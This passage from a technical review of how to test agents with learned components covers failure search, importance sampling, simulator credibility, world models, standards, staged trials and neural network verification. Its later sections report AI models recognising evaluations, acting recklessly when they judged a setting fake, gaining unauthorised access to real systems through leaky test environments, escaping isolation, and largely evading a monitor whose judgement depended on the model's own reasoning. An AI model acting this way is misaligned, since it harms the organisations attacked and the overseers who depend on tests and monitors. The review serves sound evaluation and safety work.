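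The CARLA results show a clear trade-off between the number of crashes found and their variety. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into only two groups by movement. SeqDivFuzz found about a quarter as many, in more than eight groups. On BipedalWalker, by contrast, the three methods that found the most crashes also found the most varied movements. Kang and colleagues conclude that SeqDivFuzz is good at finding varied crash behaviour, but on BipedalWalker its high score is for variety in starting conditions, and its score for variety in movements is the lowest possible.

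Very few starting conditions led to crashes under more than one method, so a tester who uses two methods will probably find failures that either one alone would miss. Testers also need to weigh the number of failures against their variety. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding failures in language models, does this by counting failures of each kind only up to a cap, which would also work here. With a cap of 10, a search that finds 290 crashes of two kinds scores at most 20, while one that finds 80 crashes spread evenly over eight kinds scores 80.

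Variety also matters when developers retrain the agent on its crashes. After Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on crashes from QDFuzz, a new QDFuzz search found 41.5% fewer crashes, but an MDPFuzz search found 30.7% more. In 1,000 random tests, failures rose from 16 to 19, and the original agent had passed 15 of those 19 tests. Retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, by far the smallest set, reduced crashes under all six methods, by 2.0% to 79.5%. Developers should therefore test a retrained agent with a different search method from the one that found the crashes used for retraining.

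### Which failures count

Some simulated tests are impossible to pass, such as one in which a car starts a metre from a wall at full speed. To exclude them, Kang and colleagues ran a second, independently trained policy on every failed test and counted a crash only if that policy passed. The second policies failed 0% of random tests on MountainCar and BipedalWalker, and 2.5% on CARLA.

The check is good evidence that the remaining crashes were avoidable, but it discards avoidable crashes that both policies share. Suppose both drive too fast past a parked van that hides a child. A careful driver would have slowed down, yet the check would discard the test as impossible. On CARLA, the second policy would fail about 25 of 1,000 random tests and the tested agent about 72. If the agent also failed all 25 of those tests, the check would discard about a third of the agent's failures.

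Failures shared by two independently trained policies matter for safety because the underlying weakness may be hard to train away. Testers should keep these cases for human review instead of deleting them. Trying a third policy, or a planner with full knowledge of the scene, would also help, since a single success proves that the test can be passed.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, use a different filter. They run each test four times and give it a failure score of zero if all four runs fail. This suits their purpose of collecting successful runs for retraining, but it would be a bad rule for a safety test. If a scene causes failure 90% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all four runs fail (0.9⁴), so the filter would usually score it the same as a harmless scene.

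### From finding failures to estimating their rate

A search for failures selects hard tests, so the share of its tests that fail is not the agent's failure rate. Kanwal and colleagues write that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". The rate fell because the search had chosen harder scenes, not because the robot had become worse. Similarly, the 15.19% failure share that MDPFuzz reached on CARLA describes only the tests it chose and does not predict how often crashes would happen in use.

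Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester deliberately makes dangerous conditions more common than they are in real use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, and fail(xᵢ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Those conditions have probability p(xᵢ) in real use and q(xᵢ) in the test.

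Suppose a strong gust hits one drone flight in 10,000, and the drone crashes in 10% of those flights. The true failure rate is then 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. In 1,000 ordinary test flights, there is a 99% chance of seeing no crash. Now suppose the tester adds a strong gust to half of the 1,000 flights. About 50 of them crash, and each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is:

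50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

This is the right answer, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary random testing would need about five million flights to be as precise.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the search has missed a kind of failure. Suppose low sun also blinds the drone's camera. It affects 1% of real flights, and one in 100 of those crash, which adds 0.0001 to the true failure rate and makes it 0.00011. If every test flight has an overcast sky, the estimate stays near 0.00001, about one-eleventh of the true rate. More flights with gusts would make the estimate look more precise without correcting this error.

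Including a few flights with low sun barely helps. If one test flight in 10,000 has low sun, 1,000 flights will almost certainly include no crash caused by it. If one does occur, its weight is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100, which raises the estimate to about 10%, far too high.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits these weights by drawing a fixed share of the tests from real-use conditions. If that share is half, q(x) is always at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2. This prevents a single unexpected failure from dominating the estimate, but the tester still has to find that failure. Of the 500 ordinary flights in the example, about five would have low sun, and the chance that any of those five would crash is only 5%.

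In their own test with a simulated quadrotor, the failure region that their program had learned left out some of the failures. After a million runs, importance sampling put the failure rate below 1.38%, and ordinary sampling put it below 1.43%, when the true figure was about 1.37%. Importance sampling had a clearer advantage in their other test, in which one car brakes behind another. (How such limits work, and how many failure-free runs they require, is a separate question.)

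The size of the gain also depends on the task. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly and Sinha used importance sampling to estimate accident rates for a complete driving system on a simulated highway. They found it 2 to 20 times faster than random sampling. Even with a 20-fold speedup, a test that would have taken five million runs still takes 250,000.

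The search for failures can supply the test conditions for importance sampling. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino train a second learner to cause failures and use it to decide which conditions to make more common. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reports that falsification methods tend to settle on one failure, which makes them risky for choosing these conditions. A tester should therefore start from a varied set of failures and keep some ordinary runs.

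### Searching wording and physical conditions together

A hybrid agent may fail only when a certain instruction is given in a certain scene. For example, a robot might handle "put it by the cup" well in every scene with one cup, and handle two cups well when the instruction is precise, yet pour hot water over someone's hand when given the vague instruction in a scene with two cups. Suppose a tester has 100 wordings and 1,000 scenes, and the robot fails in just one of the 100,000 combinations. Trying each wording in a standard scene and each scene with a standard wording takes about 1,100 tests and would almost certainly miss the failure.

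Recent studies cover parts of this problem. Zhao and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and searched over 25 physical quantities, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. The VLA model π0.5 completed 98.4% of the standard tasks but only 38.0% of held-out scenes from their search. They also describe an earlier method, Q-DIG, which searches for instructions that describe the task correctly but still make a robot fail. Kanwal and colleagues discuss VLATest, which varies both scenes and instructions but does not use earlier failures to choose what to test next.

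*Alpha* (2026) tested a robot arm with physical faults and with corrupted output from its language model planner. It compared the planner with a fixed script in 75 matched pairs of runs. In the 60 pairs without corrupted output, both succeeded in the same 33 pairs and failed in the other 27. In the 15 pairs with corrupted output, the script always succeeded and the planner always failed. The runs with several faults at once did not include corrupted output, so the results do not show how a bad plan and a physical fault interact.

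None of these studies uses a guided search that varies both wording and physical conditions, but the existing methods could be extended to do this. Each test would combine an instruction with a set of physical conditions, and the search would change one or the other at each step. A diversity search could use types of wording and physical conditions as the two axes of its grid, which would force it to try unusual pairs.

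A search that changes the scene must check that the instruction still fits it. If the instruction is "pick up the bowl next to the plate" and the search moves the bowl across the table, the robot's failure is weak evidence of a flaw. Zhao and colleagues solve this with a repair step that moves the objects as little as possible to make the instruction fit again. Changes to the wording need a similar check, because a paraphrase that alters the task would produce false failures.

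Running time is another obstacle. The planner that Hounwanou and colleagues tested took nearly a minute per plan, so 100,000 plans would take more than two months on one machine. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) reduce a similar delay by finding failures in a fast simulator first and then adapting them to a slower one. A tester of a hybrid agent could begin by replacing the language model with a simple program that sends the controller whatever message the search chooses. The search could then quickly find which messages lead to danger in which scenes, and the tester could look for instructions that make the real language model send those messages.

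Estimating a failure rate is harder still, because importance sampling requires the probability of each test in real use. Engineers can measure how often strong winds occur, but few know how often a user will give a vague instruction while two cups are on the table. The language model's own randomness isn't a problem, since it is the same in the test as in use and cancels out of p/q. To estimate the probabilities of instructions, a developer could record what users say in supervised trials, along with the scenes in which they say it, and sample tests from those records. Without such records, developers can still use a joint search to find failures to fix, but they can't use it to estimate the failure rate.

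## When do results from a controlled environment hold outside it?

A search for failures can find only those its simulator can produce. If real roads are more slippery than simulated ones, a car can pass every simulated test and still hit someone. A controlled test can mislead even when the simulator is accurate. An agent that recognises the test may behave differently in use, and an environment its operators believe is sealed may be connected to real systems.

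### Replayed and closed-loop tests

The simplest simulated test replays a recording of a real drive. Waymo considers this insufficient because recorded traffic can't respond to the car. Suppose a van followed the original driver at a steady speed. If the agent brakes for a pedestrian, the replayed van keeps its speed and hits the car, although a real van driver would probably have slowed down.

Replay can also hide faults. If the agent drifts left by ten centimetres a second, the next recorded image still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so the error never builds up. On a real road, the car would be half a metre off course after five seconds. In a closed-loop test, the simulator computes each view from the car's current position, so the drift becomes visible.

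*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites earlier evidence that replay and closed-loop tests can disagree about which inputs cause failures. Replay still takes few resources and is useful for testing one component, for example to check whether a vision-language model notices a burning vehicle. Testing what the whole car then does requires a closed loop.

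### Errors in physics, sensors and people

A closed-loop simulator needs a model of everything that reacts to the agent, and each model can be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because some real failures never appear in it, while a harder one creates false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time on faults that the real machine doesn't have.

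An error in the physics can affect every run in the same way. The distance a car needs to brake to a stop is:

distance = v² / (2 × μ × g)

A car's braking distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the grip between tyre and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, with a simulated grip of 0.8, the car stops in 14.3 metres. If the real road is wet and has a grip of 0.5, the car needs 22.9 metres. With a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, the car would stop in time in every simulated run but hit the pedestrian on the real road. Ten thousand more simulated runs would not reveal the error, which is why Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against treating tests that share a modelling error as independent evidence.

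Sensor errors are harder to express in one number. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that matching the intensity setting of simulated rain to a real shower does not make it a valid test condition. Testers also have to check that the rain is realistic and that it affects the car's perception as real rain does. They can't check this by eye alone, because two images that look alike to a person can produce different responses in a neural network.

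The simulated behaviour of other people can also be slightly unrealistic. *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that combines virtual and physical traffic, broadly reproduced real traffic but with stronger oscillations. An agent following a car that speeds up and slows down too much might brake more often in the test than on the road. For a hybrid agent, simulated people must also speak realistically, because tidy written commands don't test how the planner handles someone who changes their mind halfway through a sentence.

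Only 61 of the 235 studies of these errors measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even a study that measures several may not show whether a simulator error changes a pass into a failure.

### Measuring credibility with matched cases

The most direct way to measure a simulator's credibility is to run the same cases in simulation and in reality, with the same agent, instruction and starting conditions. Suppose a tester runs 200 such cases and gets these results:

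| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 8 |

The failure rate is 7% both in the simulator and outside it, but the simulator missed 6 of the 14 real failures, and 6 of the 14 failures it reported were false alarms. Equal rates don't show that the same cases fail, so testers should publish the number of cases that failed in both settings, only in the simulator, only outside it, and in neither.

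Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend including some test cases near the pass mark, where a small error can change the result. If a drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from a tree, a simulator error of 0.05 metres would not change a pass at 0.90 metres but could turn a pass at 0.27 metres into a failure.

Someone other than the developer should choose at least some of the test cases. Euro NCAP (2025), which rates car safety in Europe, requires manufacturers that use virtual testing to first compare their simulations with physical tests. It then selects further cases at random and tests them physically, so manufacturers can't restrict the comparison to cases their simulators handle well. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the protocol allows idealised perception in some procedures, which would leave out much of what matters in an agent whose language model interprets camera images.

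Overall rates are weaker evidence when the simulated and physical tests differ. HazardArena reports that the model π0 completed 33% of hazardous tasks in simulation and 39.6% on a physical arm, but the main simulated tests used ten pairs of tasks and the physical tests used five. These results show that the hazard also occurs outside the simulator, but they don't show that the simulated rate is accurate.

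Robotics researchers often report Pearson's correlation, r, between simulated and real success rates. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the two rates are far apart. *WorldComposer* (2026), which generates simulated scenes for robots, reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks, with points close to the line where both rates are equal. *SimFoundry* (2026), another scene generator, shows how different the rates can be when the correlation is almost as high:

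| Task | Policy | Success in reality (%) | Success in simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | π0 | 100 | 34 |
| Stack dishware | π0.5 | 100 | 64 |
| Stack dishware | GR00T N1.6 | 40 | 0 |
| Store marker | π0 | 48 | 4 |
| Store marker | π0.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Store marker | GR00T N1.6 | 32 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.883 for the dishes and 0.915 for the marker, and the simulator made no penalized ranking errors. It would help a developer choose the best policy, but it greatly underestimates success rates.

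Here the simulator underestimates real success, which is less dangerous than overestimating it. But the correlation doesn't depend on the direction of the error. If the real and simulated columns for the dishes were swapped, r would still be 0.883, but π0 would succeed every time in simulation and fail two out of three attempts on the real robot. With only three policies, a correlation this far from zero would also occur by chance about three times in ten even if real and simulated success were unrelated.

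### Robot tests inside learned world models

A conventional simulator computes motion from equations that engineers wrote. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts, usually as video, what a robot's cameras would record after each action. With a learned model, developers don't have to build every object and surface by hand, and the tests can take little computing time. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot policies on a copy of a real-world benchmark in about 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

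Several 2026 studies compared policies' success rates in world models with their success rates in real runs or conventional simulators. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used six policies and the same 90 real sessions for each. *PlayWorld* (2026) compared 20 real runs of each policy with 50 generated ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) and *DreamTrue* (2026) used conventional simulators for comparison, so their results don't show how well either model matches reality.

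| Study | Reference | Correlation of success rates | Did the policy react to the generated images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Real robots | 0.989 | Yes |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | 0.983 | No |
| *PlayWorld* | Real robots | 0.877 | Yes |
| *PrimeSim* | Conventional simulator | 0.99 | Yes |
| *DreamTrue* | Conventional simulator | 0.937 (ranks only) | No |

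For rows marked "no" in the last column, the researchers gave the world model a fixed sequence of actions. This tests whether the model predicts the results of those actions, but not whether the policy would respond to a generated scene as it would to a real one.

These correlations are high enough to make world models useful for comparing policies, but the errors in the rates themselves vary in size and direction. PrimeSim's rates were within 7 points of the reference for all eight policies, with an average error of 2.8 points. A second world model in the same study gave rates that were 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points too low for the three best policies.

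Other world models make robots look better than they are. In DreamTrue, the models used for comparison showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed. The line fitted to their results was:

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while the apparent success rate of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would be almost unchanged. The mistake therefore inflates the results of the worst policies most. In a safety test, it could count a dropped cup of hot water as a successful delivery.

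The new model in DreamTrue reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 points. If the 240 action sequences were split evenly across the 24 conditions, this error corresponds to at least 17 wrong predictions. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out, leaving an overall bias of only 0.42 points, or one sequence, so an overall average would have hidden nearly all of the mistakes.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found slightly higher scores in its world model than in reality, although it used starting positions like those in the model's training data. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both models it tested made tasks easier than in reality, but it used only five real runs per task and policy. Even with 20 real runs, the standard error of a success rate can be up to 11 percentage points.

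For safety, the bigger gap is that the correlations above cover success but not risk. A world model could predict success rates almost perfectly and still miss a collision that happens once in 1,000 runs. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a world model used for evaluation should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risk profile. PlayWorld's researchers came closest to checking the risk profile, because they also compared types of failure that people had labelled.

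In RoboWorld and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, language models also judged the generated results. Zhan and colleagues found that a language model judge missed or misidentified most hazards in unsafe executions, so a safety test would need a better judge as well as an accurate world model.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and its three levels

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published ISO/PAS 34506 on 7 October 2026. The document sets out how to qualify open-loop and closed-loop virtual test environments for automated driving. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international standard of its kind and can support the evidence that manufacturers must provide under UN Regulation No. 185.

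The standard has three levels: the performance of the simulation environment, the process of developing it, and its use. An earlier scheme from the University of Warwick, whose researcher Siddartha Khastgir later co-led the ISO work, has the same levels and explains them in more detail. In WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023), they work as follows:

| Level | What assessors check |
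|---|---|
| Performance | Drive the same route in reality and in simulation, then compare the raw sensor data and how other road users respond |
| Development process | Audit how the developers built the simulator and how they check its code and calculations and manage new releases |
| Usage | Audit the skills of the people who build and use it, and whether its documentation states its limits |

Under the Warwick scheme, a simulator must pass all three checks. Accurate sensor data doesn't help a tester simulate snow if the simulator has no model of it, and a skilled team can still get wrong answers after a faulty update.

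Qualifying a simulator doesn't make the driving system safe. The ISO document excludes the driving system's performance and the validation of individual models, such as those for a single sensor or for vehicle dynamics. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) found that five other frameworks assess single models but not the complete simulation. Those frameworks also rely largely on what suppliers report about themselves. A developer needs evidence for both the individual models and the complete simulation, and outsiders need some way to check it.

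For hybrid agents, comparing raw sensor data, as in the Warwick scheme, would not show whether simulated users give realistic instructions or whether the language model's answers are delayed as much as on the real machine. A policy lead at Wayve, a driving company that contributed to the ISO standard, told Highways News that the company hopes the standard will cover the latest advances in simulation. For now, a developer who uses a learned world model should provide its own matched cases.

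### Waymo's simulator and critic

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for simulated drives. It is based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout and other road users, and set the weather and time of day by describing them in words. They can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for instance to see whether the car could have gone ahead safely instead of giving way.

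This lets the company test events that its cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. For the same reason, there may be no recording to check the result against. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulator matches reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest checking such simulators on unfamiliar viewpoints, other road users' reactions, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors.

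One check would be to leave recordings of a rare condition, such as heavy snow, out of training, have the model generate that condition, and compare the result with the omitted recordings. Good agreement would be indirect evidence that the model is also accurate for conditions nobody has recorded.

In December 2025, Waymo described its simulator as one of three products built on a single foundation model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator creates tests, and the Critic checks simulated and real trips for poor driving. When the Critic flags an event on the road, the system generates a better response and trains the Driver on it. The Simulator then tests the new Driver, and the Critic checks the result. Waymo uses its safety process to decide whether to release the new Driver.

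When the three products share a model, an improvement in how it represents cyclists can help all of them, and the Critic can examine far more driving than people could. Waymo says the Driver risks "grading its own homework" without a good Critic.

The shared model brings back some of that risk. For example, if it poorly represents a tow rope between two vehicles, the Driver might try to pass between them, the Simulator might never generate such a rope, and the Critic might fail to flag the attempt.

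Blind spots shared by the Driver and the Critic could make undetected mistakes much more common. Suppose the Driver mishandles one unusual scene in 1,000 and the Critic misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are unrelated, one unusual scene in 100,000 contains an undetected mistake. If half the Driver's mistakes come from a blind spot that the Critic shares, the figure is about one in 2,000, or 50 times as many.

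Waymo has some protection against this because it uses feedback from riders and communities, expert judgement, and a separate onboard layer that checks trajectories. Basing the World Model on Genie 3 may also give the Simulator information that the Driver lacks. But the company doesn't say in its posts how often the Driver and Critic miss the same hazard. An outside evaluator could measure this by comparing the Critic's reports with evidence that doesn't depend on the foundation model, such as collision records, injury claims, and drives that trained reviewers have checked without seeing those reports.

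### From simulation to a supervised trial

Developers can replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages. Lambertenghi and colleagues define these "in-the-loop" stages but warn that the labels do not specify exactly which parts are real.

| Step | What becomes real | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The agent's software | Faults in the code and its interfaces | Effects of the real hardware |
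| Hardware in the loop | Hardware such as the onboard computer | Late answers, overheating, lost messages | How the whole machine moves |
| Vehicle in the loop | The vehicle, in partly or fully virtual surroundings | Real braking, steering and vibration | How it handles a fully real scene |
| Closed track | Road, weather and physical props | Sensor errors in real light and rain | Situations nobody staged |
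| Silent running | The public and the working environment | Poor proposals in real situations | What would have happened next |
| Supervised trial | The agent's control of the machine | Errors that build up in real use | Failures that the supervisor prevents |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is especially important for a language model because an answer that takes half a second on a server may take several seconds on a hot onboard computer. The test should use the released model and settings.

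In silent running, the agent receives live sensor data and proposes actions while a person or the existing controller stays in charge. An insulin controller could run this way beside a patient's usual pump. This exposes the agent to real conditions at little risk, but it has the same weakness as replay. If the agent proposes two units and the pump gives one, the next glucose reading reflects one unit. Testers can see that the proposal was unusual, but not how it would have affected the patient's glucose.

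In a supervised trial, the agent's actions affect what it observes next, but the supervisor must have time to intervene. A car at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres during a two-second delay. Each intervention also prevents developers from seeing what would have happened without it. They can simulate the missing outcome, but the result again depends on the simulator.

Each stage can check the previous one. Before a supervised trial, developers should write down how many interventions they expect. If the simulator predicted two per 1,000 kilometres and supervisors make nine, the developers should find out why before they remove the supervisors. After changing the model, a sensor or the simulator, they should decide which comparisons to repeat.

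Some uncertainty remains even after all these steps. Waymo says that neither simulation nor driving under human supervision can replace "actual fully autonomous miles". This view favours Waymo over newer competitors, because it has more than 200 million such miles, but the reasoning is sound, since a supervisor changes what happens. The first unsupervised trips are therefore partly a test, and the developer should limit them to places and conditions where a failure would do the least harm.

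### Agents that recognise a test

Results from an accurate simulator could still fail to hold outside it if the agent behaves differently because it is being tested. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from general-purpose language models working without a learned controller, in conversations and coding tasks.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

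This measures an ability the models show when asked, and doesn't show that they look for signs of a test on their own or act on them. Li and colleagues also found that the result depends on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, because some models' writing looks more like real use than others', and they corrected for this.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites work in which adjusting a model's internal activations changed its behaviour in tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Even so, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment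 assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation (Anthropic, 2026).

A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it expects someone to check, or worse because it expects no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives an example of the second. In a simulated security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic cautions that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use.

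Whether a narrow adviser could behave differently in a test depends on what inputs it receives and what it can do with them. The insulin adviser in the trial by Lops and colleagues is a small model with only three simple inputs. A glucose reading of 145 looks the same whether it comes from a patient or a simulator, and the adviser has no record of earlier readings that might reveal a pattern. It is therefore very unlikely to distinguish a test from real use, let alone change its dose because of one.

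A large general-purpose model that plans for a household robot is a more plausible case. It may receive camera images, a long history and a detailed prompt, any of which could reveal that it is in a simulator. A driving model that only gives hints falls between the two. It may be able to tell generated images from real ones, but there is no evidence here that such a model deliberately changes its hints.

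Simulated images can also change a network's output even if the network doesn't recognize them as simulated, so testers can look for a difference without first settling whether it does. They can start by training a simple classifier to tell the adviser's simulated inputs from its real ones. If a good classifier can't separate them, the adviser probably can't either. If it can, testers know which clues to remove, such as scene names, missing sensor noise or suspiciously round numbers.

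The second step is to compare actions by recreating inputs from silent running in the simulator and counting how often the agent's proposal changes from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Testers can also add or remove a sentence that says the scene is simulated. For a planner that controls a robot, any change in how much danger it accepts should count as a failure, because the planner could mistake a real kitchen for a simulated one.

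### When the test environment is not closed

The September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The same outside partner had built all four test environments.

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It initially treated them mainly as operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated problems this severe.

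The models did not all make the same mistake. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns, it acted on the company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the business was real lowered this only to 67%, while a notice that access was forbidden lowered it to 23% and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. Testers should therefore state what an agent may and may not touch, instead of relying on a statement that nothing is real.

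These were general-purpose models doing security exercises, so the incidents are weak evidence of how an insulin adviser or a driving model would behave. But the failure of isolation matters for any test rig, because it began with a human configuration mistake. If a robot planner's "simulated" commands reach a real arm, they can injure someone without any harmful intent.

Isolation can also fail in other ways. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave a model internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

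Isolation is a safety requirement, and developers must test it like any other. Before the agent runs, a simple program should try to reach outside systems from every part of the test environment, and every attempt should fail. Developers should repeat this test after every configuration change, including those made by contractors. They also need a monitor outside the environment that stops the run if any traffic gets out.

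That monitor should not depend on the agent's account of its actions. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning described the setting as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The delay in finding the incidents is another reason to check during the run, since a later search can explain what happened but can't undo a command that has reached a machine. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was not found until August. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

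Developers should also test the stop command. In the fourth incident, the model recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in the surrounding code kept it going. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to finish and entered a real system. On a test bench with a real pump or robot arm, developers should disconnect the tubing or cut the power to the motors, send a harmless command to confirm that nothing moves, and then check that the stop command ends the run.

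## What can be proved about such an agent?

A proof can rule out failure in every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, whereas a million simulated runs without a failure don't rule out a failure in the next one. For an agent with learned parts, the statement proved may be about the outputs of a neural network, the movement of the machine it controls, or the probability of an accident. Each proof uses a mathematical model, so it holds for the real machine only to the extent that the model describes the machine accurately.

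Proofs about learned components are still uncommon. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appeared in 130 of them, but only 31 applied any formal method to a component built with machine learning.

### Proofs about the network

A proof about a network shows that for every input in a stated region, the output stays in a stated safe set. Suppose a tiny network steers a drone back to its path. Its input x is the drone's drift in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right, and its output y is the speed of the correction in metres per second. It has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero:

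h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y must never exceed 1.5 when the drift is at most 1 metre either way. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it can't prove the requirement because it extends above 1.5. It is too wide because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require the drone to be on both sides of its path at once.

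Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is exactly 0, so y is at most 1. The other half gives the same limit. Each of the infinitely many permitted drifts falls in one of the halves, so the requirement holds for all of them.

Verification tools repeat these two steps, bounding and splitting, on much larger networks. The number of possible splits makes this difficult. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools compute tighter bounds so that they rarely need to split.

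In 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex, a network with 300 neurons was at the limit of what could be verified. They tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

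"Settled" doesn't mean "safe". For 139 of the questions, the tools proved the property, and for the other 47 they found an input that breaks it. Across the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. These are some of the winner's results:

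| Task | Parameters per network | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small images, simple networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 |
| Classifying small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

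The winner settled only 38 of 60 questions about networks trained to be robust, but the organisers had chosen some of those questions because an earlier run of the same tool had failed on them. The share of questions a tool settles therefore depends heavily on how the organisers choose them.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition had 138 million, but some questions about it allowed only one pixel to change. The 68-million-parameter image generator had only five inputs that could vary. In the benchmark built to test vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, the networks had at most 76,000 parameters, and each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. Another benchmark covers a robot's camera that shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs about such small changes help against sensor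 noise, but they don't cover larger changes, such as a child walking into view.

The tools can also be wrong. One gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, another gave 58, and the competition winner gave one. Some proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers, which can change the result close to a limit. A developer can reduce these risks by using two independent tools, or a tool that writes out its proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require checkable proofs in future competitions.

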